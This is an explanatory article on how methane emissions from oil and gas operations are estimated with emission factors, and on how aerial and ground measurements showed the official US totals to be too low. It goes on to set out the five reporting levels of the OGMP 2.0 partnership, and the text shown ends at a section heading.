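# From emission factors to measurement in methane reporting, and whether AI compute reporting could follow

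## How methane emissions are reported without being measured

Methane is the main component of natural gas and a potent greenhouse gas, and some of it escapes at every stage between the well and the customer's burner. Oil and gas companies report these losses to regulators, and governments report national totals to the United Nations. For decades, companies and governments calculated most of these figures by multiplying counts of wells, valves and other equipment by standard emission rates. Field measurements later showed that the calculated totals were often far too low, and regulators in the United States and Europe, along with a UN-run partnership of companies, began to ask for measurements instead. This history is relevant to whether AI developers could move from calculated to metered figures for the computing power they use.

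The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in its *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026) that oil operations emit 45 million tonnes of methane a year and natural gas operations emit 36 million. Fossil fuels, including coal, account for around 35% of methane emissions from human activity. About 80% of the oil and gas emissions come from "upstream" operations, meaning the wells and the equipment around them. Burning gas releases less carbon dioxide per unit of energy than burning coal or oil, but enough escaping methane could cancel that climate advantage.

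### Where the gas escapes

Gas leaks unintentionally past valves, flanges and connectors, and from the ends of open pipes. Operators also vent gas deliberately, such as when they empty a compressor or a length of pipe before repairs. Many remote sites vent it through pneumatic controllers, which move valves using the pressure of the gas itself instead of compressed air or electricity. These controllers release gas each time they act, and some bleed continuously. Flaring, the burning of unwanted gas, turns most of the methane into carbon dioxide but leaves some unburnt. Gas also escapes when equipment fails or is damaged, such as when a well blows out or an excavator cuts a pipeline. A gas storage well at Aliso Canyon in California leaked from 2015 into 2016.

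The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, calls all of these emissions "fugitive" in *Fugitive Emissions*, a chapter of its 2019 guidelines for national inventories. American engineering studies often use "fugitive" only for leaks, so two documents can give very different "fugitive" totals for the same equipment.

### The formula and an example

A calculated estimate needs two numbers for each kind of source. Activity data, in the definition of the IPCC's *Glossary* (2019), give the magnitude of a human activity that results in emissions; here that usually means a count of wells, valves or hours of operation. An emission factor is an assumed average emission per unit of that activity. The reporter multiplies the two and adds up the products:

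E = Σ (Aᵢ × EFᵢ)

E is the total for the year, Aᵢ is the activity data for source type i, and EFᵢ is its emission factor. The *Introduction* (2024) to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s general compilation of factors for air pollutants adds a term for control equipment. If a device captures or destroys ER per cent of the gas, the reporter multiplies the estimate by (1 − ER/100).

Suppose a hypothetical gas site has 100 valves, two storage tanks and ten intermittent pneumatic controllers. American facilities take their emission factors from tables in Subpart W, the oil and gas part of the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. J. J. Keller's *Table W-1 to Subpart W of Part 98* (2025), a compliance publisher's copy of the current table, lists 1.83 standard cubic feet (scf) of gas an hour for leaks around a storage tank and 8.8 for an intermittent controller. The current table has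 no factor for individual valves, so the valve factor below comes from an older table for the eastern United States, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces.

| Source | Count | Factor (scf of gas per hour, each) | Hours in the year | Gas per year (scf) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valves | 100 | 0.027 | 8,760 | 23,652 |
| Storage tanks | 2 | 1.83 | 8,760 | 32,062 |
| Intermittent controllers | 10 | 8.8 | 8,760 | 770,880 |
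| Total | | | | 826,594 |

If methane makes up 80% of the gas, the site's reported emissions are about 12.7 tonnes of methane for the year. More than nine-tenths of that total comes from the controllers, though nobody has measured emissions from any of them.

Reported emissions depend heavily on which table of emission factors a company uses. The factor for a low-bleed controller, a type that releases a small continuous stream, was 1.39 scf an hour in the older table and is 6.8 in the current one, which the EPA issued with its *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* (2024). A company that changed nothing in the field would now report almost five times as much from its low-bleed controllers, but less from any high-bleed controllers, whose factor fell from 37.3 to 21.

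### Where the factors came from

Many American emission factors come from a single research programme, which the EPA and the gas industry's Gas Research Institute funded between 1991 and 1996. The sponsors wanted to know whether switching from coal and oil to gas would slow warming. *Methane Emissions from the Natural Gas Industry* (Harrison, Shires and colleagues, 1996), the summary of a fifteen-volume report, says the researchers used factors because "it is impractical to measure every source continuously for a year." They measured a sample of sources, averaged the results for each type of equipment, and multiplied each average by the national count of that equipment.

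*Estimate of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Natural Gas Industry* (Kirchgessner, Lott and colleagues, 1997) describes the fieldwork. Teams screened nearly 200,000 components at 33 facilities and worked out an average leak rate for each type of component. At metering stations, they released a tracer gas at a known rate beside the source and compared the concentrations of the two gases downwind. If methane was three times as concentrated as the tracer, the station was emitting methane at three times the tracer's rate. For buried pipes, they isolated the leaking section and metered the gas needed to keep its pressure constant. They calculated many irregular releases, for instance from a vessel's volume and pressure and the number of times a year that operators emptied it.

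The total for 1992 was 6.04 million tonnes, plus or minus 2.01 million, or about 1.4% of gross gas production. This was roughly twice the two previous estimates for the US industry, which were based on far less data. Later measurements would discredit the emission factors used here, but those factors also came from measurements, which had corrected the earlier estimates.

The sample was small for some sources. Pneumatic devices at production sites accounted for a tenth of the national total, but their emission factor was based on 44 field measurements, supplemented by site information and manufacturers' data. Kirchgessner and colleagues picked sites at random from lists such as industry membership rolls, but companies could decline, and the researchers conceded that the final set "was not truly random". They checked the data for bias and had industry experts review the work, which helps with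 known differences such as region or type of equipment, but less with the possibility that owners of badly run sites were the most likely to decline. Their error ranges for individual source types also assumed a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, which poorly describes a population in which a few sources emit far more than the rest.

The study's numbers nevertheless stayed in use for a long time. The EPA took emission factors from it for about 100 sources in the US national inventory. The 2019 IPCC guidelines still cite it for the methane that escapes when crews complete a conventional oil well.

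### Why regulators accepted them

The most obvious reason to use emission factors is cost. The IPCC describes measurement programmes as time consuming and very costly, and adds that some sources, such as tanks, can be hard to reach or dangerous to measure, whereas counting valves takes only an equipment list. Factors also make reports consistent, because two companies with identical equipment will declare identical emissions. An inspector can audit the result from a desk by checking the count against maintenance records and redoing the multiplication, which isn't possible with a single field measurement.

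The EPA acknowledges the limits of emission factors. It prefers tests or continuous monitors at the source and advises against using factors to set permit limits or to judge whether a site complies with the law. Results from the tests behind some factors differ tenfold or more. Companies also tend to test equipment when it is new and when they believe it is working properly, which can bias the average.

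According to the same guidance, users should expect about half of all sources to emit more than the factor. This holds if emissions are spread evenly around the average. But if a few super-emitters release a large share of the methane, as field measurements later found, most sites emit less than the factor and a few emit many times more. The factor may still give a fair national total if the original sample included a representative share of the highest emitters, but almost no individual site emits close to that amount.

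### Three reports that readers confuse

A facility's report to its regulator covers one operation for one year. According to EPA's *Subpart W Information Sheet*, a US oil or gas facility must report if it emits at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Carbon dioxide equivalent is the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as the greenhouse gases emitted. For onshore production, a single "facility" can include one owner's wells across an entire geological basin.

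Subpart W allows several methods. For leaks, some operators multiply their number of components by a "population" factor, as in the example above. Others survey the site and apply a much higher "leaker" factor only to the components they find leaking. CustomsMobile's *Table W-2 to Subpart W of Part 98* (2025) gives 5.5, 9.6 or 16 scf an hour for a leaking valve at a production site, depending on the survey method. These are roughly 200 to 600 times the old average for all valves, which suggests that few valves account for the leakage. Operators calculate other emissions from process data, and can measure emissions from some equipment directly.

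A company's public report has a wider boundary and may cover assets in several countries, including some the company partly owns but does not run. The main international framework is the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0), a voluntary scheme under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). *A Blueprint for MRV* (monitoring, reporting and verification), a UNEP working paper by Carreras, Demeter and colleagues, explains that companies at the partnership's lower reporting levels still use generic emission factors. UNEP publishes totals for each company, but it publishes figures for individual assets only if the company agrees.

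A national inventory is a government's estimate of emissions across its whole territory, which it submits to the UN. It has no size threshold, and it includes sources that no operating company would report, such as abandoned wells and leaks from household appliances. In the United States, the EPA both collects the facility reports and compiles the inventory, so the two are easily confused. The facility reports do not add up to the inventory, because operations below the reporting threshold do not file. The EPA needs national equipment counts and emission factors to estimate emissions from those operations. A company's public total, its Subpart W filings and the national inventory can therefore all differ even if no one has made a mistake.

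### The IPCC's tiers

The IPCC sorts methods for national inventories into three tiers, and governments choose a tier separately for each segment of the industry, such as production, processing or pipelines.

Under Tier 1, a government multiplies a national statistic, usually the volume of oil or gas, by a default factor from the guidelines. Some defaults depend on local practice. For each onshore oil well drilled and hydraulically fractured, the factor is 6.63 tonnes of methane without gas capture or flaring and 0.81 tonnes with either. A government that assumes the wrong practice will misstate emissions from these wells by a factor of about eight. The IPCC warns that Tier 1 estimates may easily be wrong by an order of magnitude or more and calls the method a last resort. Several governments also objected, in a footnote to the chapter, that its new equations and factors for oil exploration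 were premature.

Tier 2 uses the same equations as Tier 1 but replaces the default factors with country-specific ones, taken from national studies or from more detailed work done in an earlier year. Tier 3 assesses each facility individually, using equipment lists, gas analyses and records of blowouts and ruptures. Under the guidelines, governments should use Tier 3 wherever the detailed data are readily available, then Tier 2, and fall back on Tier 1 only for segments that contribute little to emissions.

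A country can reach Tier 3, the IPCC's top tier, with a very good equipment list and few new measurements. For this tier, the IPCC accepts either measurements or "rigorous emission source models", and the data it lists include country-specific emission factors for equipment leaks.

### Bottom-up, top-down, source and site

All the methods so far produce bottom-up estimates, which add up emissions from individual sources. For a top-down estimate, researchers measure methane in the air over a site or region, for instance from an aircraft or satellite, and infer how much that area emits. Source-level figures cover one piece of equipment or process, and site-level figures cover everything a facility emits.

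A "bottom-up" total adds up emissions from a list of sources, whether or not anyone measured them. Even an operator who metered every listed source could miss one that nobody listed. A site-level measurement includes the unlisted source but may not show which piece of equipment is responsible. It is therefore useful to have both and to compare source-level totals with independent site-level measurements to explain or correct the difference, which Carreras and colleagues call reconciliation.

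### What a factor leaves out

Suppose a worker at the invented site leaves a tank hatch open and one controller jams in the venting position. The site still has 100 valves, two tanks and ten controllers, so it still reports 12.7 tonnes. It would also report 12.7 tonnes if the company replaced every worn seal and halved its leaks. Under population factors, an operator can lower the reported figure by removing equipment or swapping it for a type with a lower factor, but not through better maintenance.

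Flares show how large the error can get. According to the IPCC, the usual assumption is that a flare at a production site burns 98% of the gas and the other 2% escapes. If the flame goes out, all of the gas escapes, which is fifty times the calculated amount, but the calculation stays at 2% until someone notices and records the outage.

The original averages may not include such events either. The EPA notes that testers usually work under normal operating conditions and generally avoid conditions that cause short-term swings in emissions. Kirchgessner and colleagues added amounts for emergency releases and severed pipelines, partly from company records, but those records can't include releases that nobody noticed. Unnoticed failures can therefore be missing from both the tests behind the factor and the equipment count, and each omission lowers the reported total.

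## Field measurements that contradicted the reported totals

Unnoticed failures might have been too rare to change the totals much. To find out, researchers had to measure emissions from whole sites, including any faults, and compare the results with the official figures. By 2012 they had good reason to do so, because US gas production had been growing quickly since about 2005 and published estimates of its methane emissions disagreed. Over the next four years, many teams took measurements on the ground and from the air. *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2018) combined their results into a national estimate that later researchers have used as a benchmark.

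### From single sites to a national total

Alvarez and colleagues relied mainly on measurements taken just downwind of facilities such as well sites and compressor stations. A team measures the methane in air that has blown across a site and estimates the whole facility's emissions. The operator gets little or no warning, so staff can't fix problems beforehand. The researchers used the full distribution of measured emission rates, including the rare very high ones, to estimate emissions from all facilities nationwide.

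Alvarez and colleagues then checked this method against top-down estimates that other teams had made, mostly from aircraft, for nine production areas that supply about 30% of US gas. Their method's total for the same areas differed from the top-down total by 11%, which was within the margin of error.

The national estimate for 2015 was 13 million tonnes of methane, plus or minus about 2 million. This was 2.3% of gross gas production and about 60% above the EPA's inventory.

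| Segment | Alvarez and colleagues (million tonnes, 2015) | EPA inventory (million tonnes, 2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Gathering (moving raw gas from wells to processing plants) | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Processing | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Transmission and storage | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Local distribution | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Oil refining and transport | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Total | 13 | 8.1 |

Production sites account for about four-fifths of the gap. The last two rows match because Alvarez and colleagues used the EPA's own numbers there, so any error in those numbers is in both totals. Statistical uncertainty can't explain the difference, since the low end of their range, about 12 million tonnes, is above the high end of the EPA's, about 10 million. At this rate of loss, the escaped methane warms the climate about as much over 20 years as the carbon dioxide from burning the gas, and about 31%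 as much over a century.

Aerial surveys may overstate emissions because crews fly by day, when sites may emit more because staff are at work. Ground measurements that agree with the aerial ones don't rule this out if the ground crews also worked mostly in daylight. Alvarez and colleagues considered a daytime bias and judged it unlikely to explain the gap. The main evidence for the bias came from the Fayetteville shale in Arkansas. Rutherford, Sherwin and colleagues (2021) note in *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production* that operators there were carrying out an unusually large number of liquids unloadings, which clear liquid from a gas well and often vent gas. A daytime bias in that field may not apply nationally, but neither team had round-the-clock measurements that could rule out a national bias.

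### Malfunctions that the factors missed

Alvarez and colleagues concluded that the EPA's inventory was too low because the measurements it was based on had missed equipment that was operating abnormally. Part of their evidence was an earlier survey in which a crew filmed about 8,000 production sites from the air with an infrared camera. About 4% of the sites had a large visible plume, and 90% of those plumes came from storage tank hatches and vents. Routine operations could not explain so many plumes. The camera never detected emissions from pneumatic controllers or ordinary equipment leaks, the two largest sources in the EPA's inventory.

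In *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions*, Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues (2017) had tested the same explanation in the Barnett Shale of Texas. They simulated the emissions of every component on the region's production sites, and the total was only two-thirds of what researchers had measured at whole sites. Some operations release a lot of gas by design, but they would have had to happen more than ten times as often for the simulation to match the number of high-emitting sites. They attributed the remaining emissions to faults, like the open tank hatch in the earlier example.

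People who collect data for emission factors have difficulty finding such faults. Owners of badly run sites may refuse them entry, and workers at other sites may take more care when they expect a measurement team. Some of the largest leaks are also dangerous or impossible to measure up close. At gas transmission and storage stations, for example, researchers could measure very large leaks through isolation valves from downwind but not with on-site instruments.

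### Why a small sample usually gives too low a figure

Even a random sample can give a badly wrong estimate of total emissions when a few sites emit most of the gas. Suppose a region has 1,000 sites, of which 990 emit 0.5 kg of methane an hour and the other 10 emit 200 kg an hour. The 990 ordinary sites emit 495 kg an hour in total and the 10 super-emitters emit 2,000 kg, so 1% of the sites emit 80% of the region's true total of 2,495 kg an hour.

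A regulator who doesn't know this picks 30 sites at random, measures them accurately, and multiplies the average by 1,000.

| Super-emitters in the sample | Chance | Estimated total (kg an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 500 |
| One | 23% | 7,150 |
| Two or more | 3% | 13,800 or more |

With a sample of 30, the imaginary regulator's factor gives a fifth of the true total of 2,495 about three times out of four, and nearly three times the total or more the rest of the time. No sample of that size can produce a figure close to the true total. The average of many repeated surveys would be about right, but regulators tend to commission one study and use its factors for decades. With a sample of 44, the number of measurements behind the 1990s factor for pneumatic devices, the regulator would still miss every super-emitter 64% of the time. With 300 sites, that chance falls below 3%.

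The sample would also show very little sign of the problem, because in the most likely case all 30 measurements are 0.5 and the calculated margin of error is zero.

### Whether better factors could fix the total

Alvarez and colleagues also rebuilt the EPA's inventory for production sites using newer measurements of individual components. Their total was within about 10% of the EPA's, so they concluded that outdated emission factors were not the main problem. This suggested that adding up emissions component by component might never capture the super-emitters.

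Rutherford and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They collected about 3,700 measurements of individual components from six studies and built a model of roughly a million American wells. The model draws each leak at random from those measurements instead of giving every valve the same average, so rare large leaks turn up about as often as they did in the field. They ran the model 100 times and estimated that production sites emitted 6.6 million tonnes of methane in 2015, against 3.6 million in the EPA's inventory. Their estimate agreed with that of Alvarez and colleagues within the margin of error, and the modelled spread of emissions across sites matched site-level measurements.

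The higher total came mostly from better data on two sources, since drawing at random doesn't raise the average on its own. Rutherford and colleagues estimated emissions from storage tanks at 2.3 million tonnes above the EPA's figure and equipment leaks at 1.4 million tonnes above. Together these differences exceed the gap between the two totals, because estimates for some other sources were lower than the EPA's.

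For tanks, the EPA had used figures that operators calculated with simulation software. These figures covered gas bubbling out of stored oil but largely left out gas escaping through open hatches, rust holes and faulty pressure-relief valves. In the measurements, such failures were about ten times as frequent as the inventory assumed, and each released about ten times as much gas.

Fewer components were leaking than the EPA's factors implied, but those that were leaked much faster, so the errors partly offset each other. At gas wellheads in the western United States, the average leaking valve emitted about six times the EPA's figure, and the average wellhead emitted 3.4 kg a day, compared with the EPA's 0.7. The factors for the eastern states came from about 100 leaks measured in the 1990s, when the region produced less than 5% of the country's gas. By the time of the study, it produced about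 28%.

The model's agreement with site-level measurements is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of its tank measurements came from one campaign around Fort Worth, Texas. Its counts of components per piece of equipment came largely from the same early 1990s data that the EPA used. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge both problems and reply that the EPA's inventory is based on even less data.

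If they are right, a contradicted total doesn't by itself show that a regulator needs to measure every site, because updated factors that include failures could correct the national figure at a much lower cost. But those factors wouldn't show which site had the open hatch or whether its owner had closed it. The error may also affect other countries' totals, since some of the IPCC's default factors come from the same data as the American ones.

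### Nearly a million measurements from the air

A plane can survey thousands of sites without anyone's permission, which makes the rare large emitters much easier to find. *US oil and gas system emissions* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) combined 15 aerial campaigns over six American regions that together produce 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. According to Carbon Mapper, a non-profit that took part, the data consisted of 959,573 airborne observations.

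The aircraft could detect only fairly large plumes, so Sherwin and colleagues estimated the smaller emissions with simulations based on ground measurements and added them to the emissions the aircraft measured. On average, the six regions lost 2.95% of the gas they produced, about three times the rate in the government's national inventory. The lowest loss was 0.75%, in a highly productive gas region, and the highest was 9.63%, in a fast-growing region focused on oil. In 11 of the 15 surveys, between 0.05% and 1.66% of well sites produced more than half of well-site emissions. Pipelines and other equipment beyond the wells contributed 18% to 57% of total emissions, depending on the region.

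The threefold gap does not apply to the country as a whole. The six regions produce over half of the onshore oil but less than a third of the gas. Operators in oil-focused regions often treat gas as a by-product, and their losses look especially large as a percentage of the little gas they produce. A sample with more gas fields would probably have had a lower average loss rate.

In an article that Technology Networks republished, Sherwin noted that the survey estimates for parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado were about the same as the EPA's or lower. The national inventory can therefore be far too low even if some regional figures are about right, and a reader can't assume that any particular company has under-reported.

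The simulated part of the total introduces uncertainty too, because instruments differ greatly in what they can detect. For *Extension of Methane Emission Rate Distribution* (2023), Kunkel, Carre-Burritt and colleagues surveyed 7,474 production facilities in the Permian Basin, an oil and gas region in Texas and New Mexico, with a laser instrument that can usually detect emissions of 2 kg an hour. They found emissions at 38.3% of the facilities, far more than less sensitive surveys had. By comparing their results with those of a 2019 Carbon Mapper campaign, they calculated that the campaign had only a 50% chance of detecting a source emitting 280 kg an hour. Kunkel and colleagues work for Bridger Photonics, which sells the laser surveys, so they have a commercial interest in this comparison.

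Small sources may also matter more than the surveys of super-emitters suggest. About 70% of the roughly 15 million tonnes of methane that US onshore operations emit each year comes from sources emitting less than 100 kg an hour, according to a study cited by MethaneSAT, a satellite project of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF). Finding and fixing the biggest plumes would therefore leave much of these emissions in place. This doesn't directly contradict Sherwin and colleagues, since a site can be in the top 1% while emitting less than 100 kg an hour.

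### What a snapshot can and cannot show

An aircraft passes over a site in seconds, and many large emissions last only minutes or hours. Critics argue that researchers should not turn such brief observations into annual totals. Zimmerle, Dileep and Quinn (2024) make this objection in the most detail in *Unaddressed Uncertainties When Scaling Regional Aircraft Emissions Surveys to Basin Emission Estimates*.

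Researchers worked with seven companies in the Denver-Julesburg Basin of Colorado, which logged thousands of maintenance events while aircraft surveyed the area in 2021. For all but one company, the operators did not know where the aircraft had found methane, and the flight team did not know what the operators had logged. The researchers then compared the times and locations of the plumes with those of the logged events. Between 9% and 48% of the plumes at production sites probably came from maintenance that the operator knew about. The range is wide partly because operators recorded only the date for 43% of events, so the researchers had to simulate the time of day.

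Operators include such events in their regulatory reports, though often with imprecise estimates, so the gas detected isn't necessarily missing from the official figures. All the flights in the study began between about 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. If crews do most of their maintenance in those hours, applying the daytime rate to the whole day will overstate the total. Zimmerle and colleagues also found that plumes at compressor stations and similar facilities were too infrequent and unpredictable to support a reliable estimate. Four plumes, which together made up 19% of all the oil and gas emissions detected, did not match the location of any likely methane source.

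Intermittency alone affects a regional total less than it affects the estimate for a single site. If the super-emitters among the 1,000 imaginary sites kept changing, so that every site emitted 200 kg an hour for 1% of the time and 0.5 kg an hour for the rest, about ten sites would be emitting heavily at any moment. An aircraft that flew over all 1,000 once would typically measure a total within about a quarter of the true average of 2,495 kg an hour. One flight over a single site, however, would measure either 0.5 or 200 kg an hour, when the site's average is about 2.5. *Intercomparison of Three Continuous Monitoring Systems on Operating Oil and Gas Sites* similarly warns that in annual inventories, a few measurements of an intermittent source may misrepresent it. A survey can therefore show that a region's reported total is wrong without providing enough data to correct any one company's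 report.

Researchers have since tested how well snapshots work. *Duration of super-emitting oil and gas methane sources* (2026) describes repeated flights that Carbon Mapper made over the New Mexico side of the Permian Basin in April and May 2024. The team found 529 sources emitting about 100 kg an hour or more. In the areas it surveyed most often, it could estimate when individual emissions started and stopped. Most lasted at least two hours, and 18 sources emitted throughout the campaign.

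The team then calculated the super-emitters' total emissions over the campaign in two ways. Averaging the snapshots gave 12,700 tonnes. Adding up individual events gave between 5,980 and 14,700 tonnes, depending on whether the team assumed the shortest or longest durations consistent with the flight data. The snapshot figure falls within this range, but if the shortest durations were correct, it would be about twice the true amount. The team can reconcile the two figures only by making assumptions about missed detections and how emissions vary over the day. Super-emitters contributed roughly half of the region's methane, so halving their emissions would lower a regional total by about a quarter, which would reduce a threefold gap to a little over twofold.

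The totals from the flights also varied from one survey to the next. The first two complete scans of the most closely studied area gave totals 30–40% below the next two, largely because each scan found only two to eleven sources above 1,000 kg an hour. The researchers suggest that four scans may be enough to measure the largest sources reliably.

Snapshot measurements can also be too low. *Assessing Methane Emissions from Shale Gas Production in China* attributes 79.6% of the methane measured to super-emitters and argues that brief surveys tend to miss these intermittent sources and so underestimate the total. Satellite data in *Seasonality and Declining Intensity of Methane Emissions from the Permian* (2025) show emissions about 50% higher in winter than in summer, possibly because the equipment that separates gas from oil works less well in the cold. A campaign flown only in summer would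 therefore underestimate the Permian's annual emissions.

The hardest objection to answer is still that the flights took place only during the day. Reporting on Sherwin's study, The Durango Herald noted that emissions could be lower at night and that the team had no night-time measurements.

### Results from Canada

Some wells in Saskatchewan produce heavy oil together with sand, and operators often vent the gas that comes up with it. Festa-Bianchet, Tyner and colleagues (2023), in *Methane Venting at Cold Heavy Oil Production with Sand (CHOPS) Facilities*, measured 962 of these sites from an aircraft. The sites were venting nearly four times as much methane as the companies had reported for use in official inventories. About 80% of the emissions was gas vented from the space between the well casing and the production pipe.

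The researchers also took ground measurements at 11 sites to test whether brief flights could measure the average emissions of wells that vent unevenly. The ground and air measurements correlated strongly. This is evidence against the objection that flights capture only a snapshot of emissions, although it covers only one type of source.

For *Origins of Oil and Gas Sector Methane Emissions*, Johnson, Tyner and Conrad (2023) sent people to find the cause of methane that an aircraft had detected at sites in British Columbia. The province already required most facilities to look for leaks three times a year. Much of the remaining methane came from unburnt gas in compressor exhaust and from tanks and other equipment that vented by design. Leak surveys will not stop these emissions, because the equipment is not broken. Abnormal operation may explain the American gap, but elsewhere regulators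 may also need better figures for equipment that is working normally.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

The newest American data come largely from EDF, an environmental group that campaigns for methane rules and employed the lead author of the 2018 estimate. Its aircraft instrument, MethaneAIR, measures both large plumes and the combined emissions of small, scattered sources. *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 32 MethaneAIR flights between June and October 2023, which covered parts of 12 basins that account for 70% of US onshore oil and gas production. The researchers isolated the industry's share by subtracting estimated emissions from coal mines, livestock, landfills and other sources.

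Oil and gas operations in these areas emitted about 7.9 million tonnes of methane a year, or 1.6% of the gas produced. The EPA's inventory for 2020, the latest that could be compared area by area, gave 1.6 million tonnes. The measured figure was about five times as high overall, and the ratio ranged from 1.3 in the Barnett to 7.9 in the Greater Green River Basin of Wyoming and neighbouring states. The share of gas lost was lowest in the Appalachian and Haynesville-Bossier gas fields, at 0.9%, and highest, at nearly 8%, in the Uinta and Piceance basins, where many wells are old and produce little.

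The estimates for all 12 basins were above the EPA's figure, including those for the Appalachian and Denver-Julesburg basins, which cover much of the gas-producing land in Pennsylvania and Colorado. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that parts of those states matched the inventory. However, both basins also have large emissions from other industries or farming, and the uncertainty in their oil and gas figures is 40% or more.

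At first glance, the gap seems to have grown:

| Study | What it covered | Measured or modelled emissions | EPA figure used for comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and colleagues | Whole US supply chain, 2015 | 13 million tonnes | 8.1 million tonnes | 1.6 |
| Rutherford and colleagues | US onshore production sites, 2015 | 6.6 million tonnes | 3.6 million tonnes | 1.8 |
| Sherwin and colleagues | Six US regions | 2.95% of gas produced | About 1%, nationally | About 3 |
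| MacKay and colleagues | Parts of 12 US basins, 2023 | 7.9 million tonnes | 1.6 million tonnes (2020) | About 5 |

Most of this increase comes from the choice of area. The EPA's inventory places 21% of onshore emissions in the areas that MethaneAIR surveyed, and the other 6.1 million tonnes in areas that produce 30% of the oil and gas. MacKay and colleagues suspect this split is partly because the EPA applies the same factors to very different basins. If the inventory is right about the unmeasured areas, the onshore total is about 14 million tonnes, or 1.8 times the EPA's 7.7 million. If those areas lose gas at the same 1.6% rate as the measured ones, the total is about 10.6 million tonnes, or 1.4 times the EPA's figure. Either way, the national gap is probably much smaller than five to one and not clearly different from what it was in 2015.

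The industry may nevertheless be losing a smaller share of its gas. In the Permian, oil and gas emissions stayed at around 4 million tonnes a year from 2019 to 2023 while production rose sharply, so the share of gas lost fell from 5.2% to 3.2%. On the New Mexico side, the share fell from 4.5% to 2.1%, close to the state's target of less than 2% by 2026. This progress doesn't make the inventory more accurate.

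MethaneSAT, the satellite that followed MethaneAIR, collected data for about a year before engineers lost contact with it in June 2025. *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins* (Williams, Benmergui and colleagues, 2025) analysed the satellite's measurements of six regions. It estimated oil and gas emissions at four times the EPA's 2020 figure in the Permian and in the Eagle Ford region of Texas, and at twice that figure in California's San Joaquin Valley. For part of Turkmenistan, its estimate of methane from all sources was more than five times the figures in two global inventories. Across the border in Uzbekistan, however, its estimate of oil and gas emissions was roughly the same as the inventories' figures.

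The project's wider results cover 45 regions with half of the world's onshore oil and gas production. Overall, MethaneSAT measured emissions 50% higher than the EPA's inventory and a widely used global database. Where gas made up at least a fifth of the energy produced, emissions were three times as high as the inventories. In regions that produce almost entirely oil, they were 30% lower than the inventories. Rob Jackson, a Stanford earth scientist outside the project, said in Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution* that the findings agreed with more than a decade of evidence that the world underestimates these emissions. The lower figures for oil regions suggest that emission factors can also overstate emissions where they suit local conditions badly.

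These American comparisons all use inventories that predate the EPA's 2024 revision of its reporting rules, so they can't show whether the revision has helped. In Canada, the government has begun to use atmospheric measurements in the national inventory, and MacKay and colleagues report that this has greatly reduced the gap between measured and reported emissions.

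## The five reporting levels of OGMP 2.0 and what company reports show

A regional survey can show that an official total is too low, but it rarely identifies which of an operator's sites is responsible. The Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 asks companies to find this out by measuring whole sites and comparing the results with their source-level estimates. Members report at five levels, from Level 1, where a company calculates one figure for a whole operation, to Level 5, where it has checked its figures against site-level measurements.

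### How the partnership works

The original partnership began in 2014 under the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, an international group of governments and other organisations. In November 2020, UNEP, the European Commission, several oil and gas companies and other partners replaced it with a more demanding version, OGMP 2.0. It covers every segment of the industry and includes joint ventures that a member partly owns but does not run.

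UNEP's International Methane Emissions Observatory (IMEO) manages the partnership and reviews the companies' reports. A Steering Group sets the rules by consensus. All member companies belong to it, along with UNEP, the European Commission, EDF and the Clean Air Task Force, another environmental group. Membership is free, but each company must choose a target for reducing methane, submit a plan for improving its data, and report its emissions by 31 May each year. OGMP 2.0 (2026) now requires members whose targets ended in 2025 to set new ones that last no more than five years.

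### From one calculated figure to source-level data

At Level 1, a company reports a single emissions figure for each asset. An asset can be one plant, one platform, or all of the company's wells in a region. The company typically calculates the figure by multiplying the asset's gas production by the country's average emissions per unit of gas. OGMP 2.0's *Starters Guide* reserves this level for assets about which the company has very little information.

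Level 2 divides emissions into broad categories, such as venting, flaring and leaks. In an example from OGMP 2.0's training slides, a company multiplies its Level 1 figure by the IPCC's share for vents. This calculation makes the report look more detailed without adding any information about the company's own equipment.

At Level 3, the company estimates emissions separately for each type of source, still using generic emission factors. The partnership lists 14 core sources, including leaks, pneumatic devices, storage tanks, compressors and flares. The invented gas site's reported 12.7 tonnes, calculated from its count of valves, tanks and controllers, is a Level 3 estimate. Subpart W's factors are also generally Level 3.

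Level 4 replaces the generic factors with information about the company's own equipment. The company can measure emissions directly, work out its own emission factors from a sample, or use engineering calculations and process simulations. If the owner of the invented site tested its ten controllers and found they averaged 12 scf an hour instead of 8.8, the site's total would rise from 12.7 to about 17 tonnes. The company doesn't have to repeat the measurements every year.

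To reach Level 5, the company must also measure whole sites and reconcile the results with its Level 4 estimates. A company can start at any level and report different assets at different levels.

### What a company may leave unmeasured

Companies only have to measure sources and assets large enough to count as "material". A company ranks its assets by emissions, and the largest assets that together make up 95% of its total must move to Level 4 or 5. The *Starters Guide* gives the example of a company whose assets emit 10,000 tonnes a year. Two liquefied natural gas (LNG) plants and a group of compressor stations together emit 9,600 tonnes, so a smaller LNG plant and a ship can stay at Level 3.

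Within each material asset, the company ranks its sources in the same way. According to Carreras and colleagues, UNEP checks that at least 90% of an asset's emissions are reported at Level 4, although the partnership's guidance also accepts 70% if the company justifies this. A company therefore needs Level 4 data for about 86% of its estimated emissions under the 90% threshold, or about two-thirds under the 70% threshold.

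The ranking relies on estimates, which can come from generic factors. At the invented site, the controllers account for 93% of the Level 3 total, so the company could reach Level 4 by measuring only those and keeping the generic factor for the storage tanks, which account for 4%. An open tank hatch would not change this ranking, so the company would not find out about it. A site-level measurement at Level 5 could reveal the problem, but assets in the bottom 5% of a company's total never need one, so a serious fault there could stay out of the report.

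### The gold standard

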